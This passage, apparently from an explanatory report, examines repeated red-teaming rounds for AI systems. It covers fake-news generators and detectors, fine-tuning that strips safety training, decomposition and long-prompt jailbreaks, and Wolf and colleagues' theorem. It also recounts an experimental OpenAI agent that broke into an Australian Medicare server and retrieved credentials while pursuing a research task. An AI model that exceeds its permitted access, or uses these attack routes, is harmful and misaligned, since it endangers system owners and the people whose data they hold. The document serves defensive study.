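|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.673 → 0.186 | 0.452 → 0.138 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.723 → 0.112 | 0.340 → 0.119 |
| ENDEF | 0.711 → 0.495 | 0.611 → 0.587 |
| ARG | 0.764 → 0.552 → 0.516 | 0.656 → 0.565 → 0.504 |
| ARG-D | 0.745 → 0.360 | 0.619 → 0.501 |

DeepSeek V3 generated the new versions and was the worst at detecting them, whereas Grover was the best at detecting its own articles. Grover had been trained on thousands of labelled examples of its own text and only had to classify whether an article was written by a human or a machine. DeepSeek had to judge whether the story was true, without any such training.

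People also found the stories harder to detect. Their accuracy on a mix of real and false gossip fell from 81.2% to 48.0%, which is about chance.

The defence improved much less. After one change to its instructions, the debating detector caught 21.7% of the rewritten Weibo21 stories, up from 16.5%, and 53.4% of the GossipCop ones, up from 44.9%. The scores imply that this test contained no real news. Accuracy equals recall (the share of false stories caught) in every case, and F1 equals $2r/(1+r)$ for recall $r$, which happens only when there are no false alarms. A detector that labelled every story false would therefore have scored 100%, and Raza and colleagues' test of immunised models has the same weakness.

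Tian and colleagues stopped after two rounds because the generator's reward, which averages evasion and similarity to the original story, rose by only 0.015 in the second. This shows that the generator's improvement was slowing. It does not show that the detector had caught up, because the share of GossipCop stories that escaped detection still rose from 55.1% to 59.4%.

### Retraining a light detector with evidence

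Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, first released in January 2026 and unrelated to a 2023 detector of the same name, retrain the detector's weights and give both sides real news to consult. They run five rounds:

1. A small language model rewrites each of 500 real articles, changing a fact such as a name, a figure or an outcome. It sees related real articles as examples of news style.
2. The detector, a version of the small text classifier DeBERTa, reads each rewrite alongside the three most similar articles from a collection of about 811,000 and estimates the probability that it is real.
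3. For the rewrites that the detector catches, the system finds the five words that most influenced the verdict. A language model uses them to write advice for the generator's next attempt. The generator also sees an example that got through, and its weights change slightly after each round.
4. The detector trains on the 500 new fakes and 500 newly chosen real articles.

The researchers removed exact copies of the original articles from the collection, along with everything from the outlets that published them, so the detector could not look up the answer. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random real article as more likely to be real than a random fake, for which guessing scores 50%. The columns show results for three different training generators.

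| Training and test | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 4B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed generator, one training run | 67.64% | 71.29% | 64.10% |
| Fixed generator, five rounds | 71.36% | 68.30% | 69.90% |
| RADAR | 74.18% | 75.13% | 75.58% |
| RADAR, detector without retrieved articles | 61.65% | 59.67% | 68.43% |
| RADAR, on fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant | 69.20% | 69.35% | 69.59% |

Ma and colleagues report that RADAR's score generally rose from round to round, while training against a fixed generator was less stable and often levelled off at a lower score. The learning generator added 3 to 7 points over a fixed one in five rounds, while giving the detector retrieved articles added 7 to 15. In AdvGame, too, training the models against each other helped less than another part of the design.

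The smaller differences could be partly due to chance, since the researchers did not repeat their runs. With Qwen, a version of RADAR without the written advice and the examples scored 66.51%, almost five points lower than a detector trained with a generator that never changed. The language models tested without training scored between 56% and 68% with retrieval, but these were the same three small models, so their scores are little evidence of how a leading model with web search would perform.

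GPT-5.3 Instant was not used in training, so its fakes are a useful held-out test. RADAR scored 5 to 6 points lower on them but still beat the better of the two fixed-generator methods by 3 to 5 points. The test was not adaptive, because GPT-5.3 Instant was never given the detector's verdicts.

A score of 75% is also modest for practical use. If the detector's scores for real and fake articles followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of real articles would catch only about 24% of fakes. In a set of 1,000 articles with 50 fakes, it would catch about 12 fakes and wrongly flag about 48 real articles.

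### Style, authorship or error

A detector can separate real articles from fakes without checking facts, for example by recognising sensational language or signs of machine writing. If all the real articles in a training set are human-written and all the fakes are machine-written, the two hypothetical detectors below would get the same score on the usual test.

| Invented test articles | Flagged by detector A | Flagged by detector B |
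|---|---|---|
| True, human-written | 8% | 8% |
| False, machine-written | 92% | 92% |
| True, machine-written | 90% | 10% |
| False, human-written | 10% | 88% |

Detector A has learned to recognise machine-written text, while B has learned to recognise factual errors. More rounds would not make A detect errors as B does if each round added only articles like those in the first two rows. If honest publishers used language models to draft, translate or edit, A would flag 900 of every 1,000 true articles they produced this way. It would also pass most false articles written by people. In 2019 Zellers and colleagues had already found sites in their data that published news from automated templates.

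Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that people write differently when they try to deceive, but a language model's style stays the same whether its text is honest or not. They built two benchmarks in which language models help to complete or edit text for legitimate and malicious purposes. Style could reveal where a text came from, which is useful against impersonation, but not whether the model had introduced false information.

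*Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that existing detectors, somewhat like detector A, disproportionately flagged machine-written articles even when they were true. Tian and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since machine rewriting helped false stories pass as real. Both results make sense if detectors rely on style. A detector that associates a machine's style with falsehood will flag true machine-written news, while one that expects fake news to be sensational will pass a sober rewrite. People who checked 100 rewritten stories per dataset judged that 98% kept their original meaning, so the large drop in detection came mostly from the wording.

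The evidence that RADAR checks facts is better, but incomplete. Its detector does much worse without retrieved articles, which it would not need if machine authorship were easy to spot in this test. But the rewrites avoid copying whole sentences from the original, whereas real reports of the same event may share sentences. The detector could therefore use the retrieved articles to recognise paraphrases rather than errors. In the only example analysed word by word, the rewrite changed the name of the quoted newspaper, but the five most influential words were "spending", "modifications", "prudently", "handle" and "finances", none of which is part of that name.

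Testing a detector on machine rewrites that keep every fact would help to show whether it responds to errors. If it flags these rewrites as often as rewrites with errors, it has learned authorship or style instead. Neither Tian and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report this control. Such rewrites can also be used in training. The 2023 study found that adding paraphrased real news to the training data reduced the bias and improved detection of both human-written and machine-written fakes. Wei and colleagues describe related methods that train a detector on the same story in several styles, so that style no longer predicts the label.

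Developers can test separately whether a detector uses evidence by keeping the article fixed and changing the retrieved reports. A detector that checks facts should change its verdict when those reports contradict the article. Ma and colleagues came closest to this test by grouping articles by how much wording they shared with the closest retrieved report. Retrieval raised the detector's score by 9 to 11 points in three of the four groups, including one with only moderate overlap, which suggests that the detector does more than match near-copies. In the group with the least overlap, it scored 60.9% with or without retrieval. A new rumour is likely to fall into that group until reporters write about it.

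## Failures that further rounds do not repair

A detector can fail on a new rumour because nobody has yet reported the facts, and another round of training doesn't supply them. Developers can use another round to respond to some recurring problems, such as when a fact changes, a deletion exposes someone else's record or an attacker adapts to a new defence. More rounds help less when the cycle doesn't address the source of the failure, such as when someone else can retrain the model's parameters or when the harm comes only from several answers combined.

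### Training that someone else can undo

Defensive fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, and anyone who controls the parameters can change them again. In 2023 a team led by Xiangyu Qi used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its refusals, though by less. A customer who only wants to teach a model about their products can therefore accidentally undo some of the hardening.

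In 2024 Qi and colleagues proposed an explanation. They compared hardened models with the originals and found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of each response. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a request $x$ is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_{\le k} \mid x)\; p(y_{>k} \mid x,\, y_{\le k}),$$

where $y_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens and $y_{>k}$ is the rest. Shallow training lowers the first factor and barely touches the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it cuts the first factor for a harmful response from 0.5 to 0.0001 and leaves the second at 0.6. The response becomes 5,000 times less likely, and the model will do very well in most tests. But if anything gets it past its opening words, it has a 60% chance of finishing the harmful response, and retraining only has to change those opening words back.

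The attack success rate doesn't show whether a repair is shallow or deep, because the judge scores only finished responses. Another round of training on the same kind of refusal may just change the model's behaviour on the same few tokens again.

Qi and colleagues also trained models on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This made the models more resistant to several attacks, which suggests that better training data can fix part of the problem. They also proposed a fine-tuning method that keeps the probabilities of the opening tokens close to those of the hardened model. A company can impose this method on customers who fine-tune a model on its servers, but not on someone who has downloaded the parameters.

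In research from 2026, fine-tuning reversed most kinds of unlearning and brought out books that GPT-4o had memorised, though the deletions in *Safin-1.5* were harder to reverse.

Restricting access to the parameters is therefore the main protection. A developer that keeps them private can turn away dangerous fine-tuning jobs and repeat its attacks on each customised model. It needs to do both, because harmless training data can also weaken refusals.

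If a model's parameters are public, privacy depends on what the developer left out of the training data. Fine-tuning can't recover a phone number that the model never saw, and an attacker who supplies the number in the fine-tuning data already has it. Misinformation has no equivalent safeguard, because a model can write a false story without having learned any private information.

### Harm assembled from acceptable answers

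Suppose a company's assistant may report average salaries but not individual ones. A user asks for the average in a team of ten, which is $60,000, and then for the average among the nine who have worked there for over a year, which is $58,000. The ten salaries add up to $600,000 and the nine to $522,000, so the newest member earns $78,000. Neither answer breaks the rule, and a ban on averages for groups smaller than five would allow both.

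In 2024 David Glukhov and colleagues introduced the term "inferential adversary" for an attacker who works out forbidden information from permitted answers instead of making the model state it. Mutual information, a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, shows why a judge can miss this. If $Z$ is the forbidden fact and $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ are the answers, then

$$I(Z;\,Y_1,\dots,Y_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(Z;\,Y_i \mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1}).$$

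Each term measures how much an answer reveals about $Z$ beyond what the earlier answers revealed. A judge that reads one answer at a time assesses only $I(Z;Y_i)$, which can be close to zero for every answer. In the salary example, the second average reveals little by itself, but it reveals the salary to a user who already has the first.

Glukhov and colleagues split dangerous questions into harmless-looking ones, asked a model with safeguards each of these, and combined the answers. They obtained more of the dangerous knowledge this way than with conventional jailbreaks. The attacker has to know which pieces to ask for, though a second language model can work out much of this.

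Someone can also build a false news story from acceptable pieces, such as an accurate description of a town and an invented quotation for a novel. Training the model to refuse requests for such pieces would make it refuse many legitimate users.

A better defence is to limit the total amount each user can learn. Differential privacy does this for statistics by adding noise to every answer and tracking the total privacy loss. If each answer has a privacy loss of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a total limit of 2 allows 20 answers. But Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that limits this kind of leakage also reduces usefulness, because the same questions have honest uses.

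Monitoring can enforce such a limit only if the company sees all the questions, but an attacker can spread them over several accounts or models from different companies. Data minimisation (giving a system no more data than its task requires) works better in the salary example. If the assistant can consult only a short list of averages that the company has already checked against each other, it can't calculate the second average on request.

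### Behaviour that training makes rare

A round usually makes bad behaviour less likely without eliminating it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a suitable prompt can then bring the behaviour back. They describe the text a model produces, before anyone gives it a prompt, as a mixture of two sources:

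$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

$P_-$ is a badly behaved source with weight $\alpha$, and $P_+$ is a well-behaved one. Every sentence has a behaviour score between $-1$, the worst, and $+1$. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. The weight $\alpha$ is greater than zero.
2. The average score of $P_-$ stays at or below some negative number, $\gamma$, whatever the prompt.
3. The two sources remain distinguishable. In text written by $P_-$, each new sentence favours $P_-$ over $P_+$ by an average log ratio of more than $\beta$.
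4. The model's parameters don't change during use.

For any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is then a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with differential privacy.) The length of the prompt, in sentences, is

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

The proof works because a language model continues a text in keeping with what came before. Each sentence typical of $P_-$ multiplies the odds that $P_-$ is the source by roughly $e^{\beta}$. The odds start near $\alpha$, so they are about even after $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences.

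Because of the logarithm, making a behaviour rarer adds little protection. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. The bad source would then have a weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives prompts of one to seven sentences. Making $\alpha$ another million times smaller would add between 0.7 and 2.8 sentences.

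The researchers conjecture that hardening could even shorten the prompt needed to elicit bad behaviour. In their experiments, $\beta$ was about five times larger for a model with safety training than for the original. The bad behaviour was rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour, and a larger $\beta$ makes each sentence of the prompt more effective.

Two common defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but do not remove the problem. A protective instruction lengthens it in proportion to the instruction's length. Choosing the best of $m$ responses adds $\log m/\beta$ sentences, which is about half a sentence at most for 16 responses. In a conversation, the attacker has to write more in total because the model's early refusals become part of the text the model continues.

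Nobody can separate a real model into $P_-$ and $P_+$, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a model fine-tuned to behave badly for $P_-$. They prompted Llama 2 13B Chat with this model's text to test for disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. The chat model became disagreeable after roughly three sentences, as the estimates predicted, and a protective instruction delayed this by about one sentence. This supports the theory, but only for broad attitudes in one family of older models.

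The second assumption is demanding because it requires the worse part of the distribution to stay bad after every possible prompt, whereas any distribution can be divided into better and worse parts. The theorem also concerns tendencies, not particular facts. It might apply to a model with a slight tendency to reveal personal details, but it doesn't imply that those details would be correct or that the model would reproduce a deleted phone number.

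*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) cites Theorem 1 for the broader claim that a long enough prompt can elicit any output with a non-zero probability. The theorem doesn't establish this, because a model gives some small probability to almost any string of words, and most of those strings don't belong to a distinct, persistently bad source.

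The theorem also doesn't measure how hard it is for an outsider to find the prompt. The proof builds the prompt from $P_-$, which an outsider doesn't have, although an open model trained to misbehave might serve instead. A filter outside the model could still catch the prompt or the response. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model, but a limit of three sentences would make most assistants useless. They recommend controlling the model while it runs, for example by adjusting its internal activity.

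### Failures that nobody provokes

An agent can also do damage when nobody is trying to deceive it. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme.

The agent's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI intended the agent to use published statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) adds that the company did not plan to release this model and was running it without the full safeguards of its public products.

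Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then got the Medicare server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read internal files, retrieved credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server.

No outsider seems to have prompted the access. OpenAI set the task, and its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the access within the company's internal training and evaluation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was accidental (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). However, most of the technical account comes from OpenAI, and it has changed. The company's first email to the agency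 reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement said that the model had retrieved some.

A typical round would have missed this failure twice over. The request was an ordinary research question, so it would not appear in a set of attacks. The judge, $J(a, y)$, also sees only the request and the response. If the agent had come back with the right figure, such a judge would have passed it, and a training reward based on that verdict would have encouraged the break-in. The judge needs the record of the agent's actions, $\tau$, as well:

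$$J(a,\tau,y) = 1 \quad\text{if either the response or any action breaks the rules.}$$

Rebecca Johnson, an evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, similarly argued in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that tests should examine how agents go about their tasks, not only whether they complete them.

Developers could add tasks to the cycle whose answers lie behind a barrier, and count it as a failure if the agent breaks through instead of reporting that it couldn't find the answer. Testers would still have to think of the right barrier in advance. Microsoft's red team already imitates ordinary users, including people in distress who ask a chatbot for help, as well as attackers. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues think it is probably worse for a system to produce harmful content for an ordinary user than for someone who worked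 to obtain it, and they complain that most research assumes an attacker.

The harder problem is that the damage happened during training and evaluation. The cycle requires running imperfect models many times, sometimes with safeguards removed to test what the models can do. If those runs can reach the open internet, outsiders bear some of the risk, and each further round adds more runs. OpenAI has since tightened network restrictions in its training environments. These restrictions have to be in place before the first test, because a round can only respond to a break-in after it has happened.

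Monitoring can shorten the time before anyone notices a breach. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of past runs, which it began after its agents hacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July. It had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach occurred. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without that email.

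OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said that this allowed the company to report a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but the alarm did not prevent the breach. OpenAI was also spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for similar past incidents.

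Data minimisation probably did the most to protect patients. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the portal contained no individual claims, bank details or medical histories (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). If the server had held patient records, the same break-in could have been a serious privacy breach, however well OpenAI had trained the agent to keep secrets. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved from its outdated system to the government's better-protected open data site.

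### Red teaming as security theatre

A failure outside the tests does more harm if the tests have persuaded people that the system is safe. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argues that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk "verge[s] on security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. A US executive order, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times but didn't settle which flaws testers should look for, who should take part or what a developer must do with the findings.

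The review examined six exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at the DEF CON hacking conference. They differed in their aims, testers and resources. Only three led to published examples of specific harmful behaviour, and the developer released the full set of attacks in only one case. Some testers with limited time kept returning to categories where success was easy, so harder categories may have gone untested.

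How much a clean report should reassure anyone depends on whether an unsafe system could have earned the same report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you think a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that a red team would give a clean report to 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. After a clean report, the probability that the system is safe is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.80} \approx 54\%,$$

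barely more than before. If the team would pass only 10% of unsafe systems, the probability would be about 90%. A press release that mentions only the clean report doesn't let readers tell these cases apart.

The review relied on public documents and acknowledges that companies may test effectively in private. Such tests can protect users but may give outsiders no reason to feel reassured. Some developers have published more since 2024, including OpenAI, which published a range of failure rates for GPT-5.6.

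*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes questions that developers should answer before, during and after an exercise. These include how much risk is acceptable, whether the testers' resources match those of a real attacker, who has to fix the problems and how to tell whether the fixes worked. If developers published their answers, they would find it much harder to present a weak test as a strong one.

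Restricted access makes this problem worse, because outsiders can't check results that depend on a private attacker such as GPT-Red. Giving access to vetted independent testers would reduce the conflict, but only if they can publish what they find.

### Raising the cost of attack

Microsoft's red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, makes a more modest claim for the cycle. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues conclude from this work that securing AI systems "will never be complete", and that the aim should be to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They recommend repeated break-fix rounds and regulation for this purpose.

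This conclusion is based on experience rather than measurement, because Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues don't report how much effort an attack took before and after repeated rounds. They observe that most models still took little effort to jailbreak when they wrote. Attackers seldom needed sophisticated methods. In one operation, a model that usually refused illegal requests in text often complied when the testers placed the same instructions on an image.

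Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI suggest that developers can make jailbreaks much more expensive. This helps even if Wolf's theorem holds, because the theorem establishes that a prompt exists but not what it costs to find. Suppose stolen records are worth $5,000 and the expected cost of a successful attack is $20. If each round halved the chance of success per attempt, eight rounds would raise the cost to $5,120, and a thief who cared only about profit would give up. Real rounds won't reduce the chance of success so regularly, and a government spreading propaganda may not care about profit.

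The effort an attack takes matters much less for the other failures. Someone with a copy of the parameters can retrain the hardened model to avoid its defences. An inferential adversary asks ordinary questions, which take no extra effort. OpenAI's agent was trying to obtain a statistic and had no reason to weigh the effort of a break-in against its value.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues expect prompt injection to follow the same course as buffer overflows, a programming fault that attackers exploited widely in the early 2000s. Layers of defence have since made these faults much less of a problem without eliminating them. The comparison may be too hopeful, because a program can prevent many overflows by checking the length of its input, but there is no comparably exact check for whether a sentence in an email is information or an instruction.

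Their advice for private data doesn't depend on that forecast. They say that if a model reads untrusted text, its developers must assume it may produce any output, including any private information they have given it. This is another reason for the invented company to leave identity checks to ordinary software and give the assistant only the verified customer's record.
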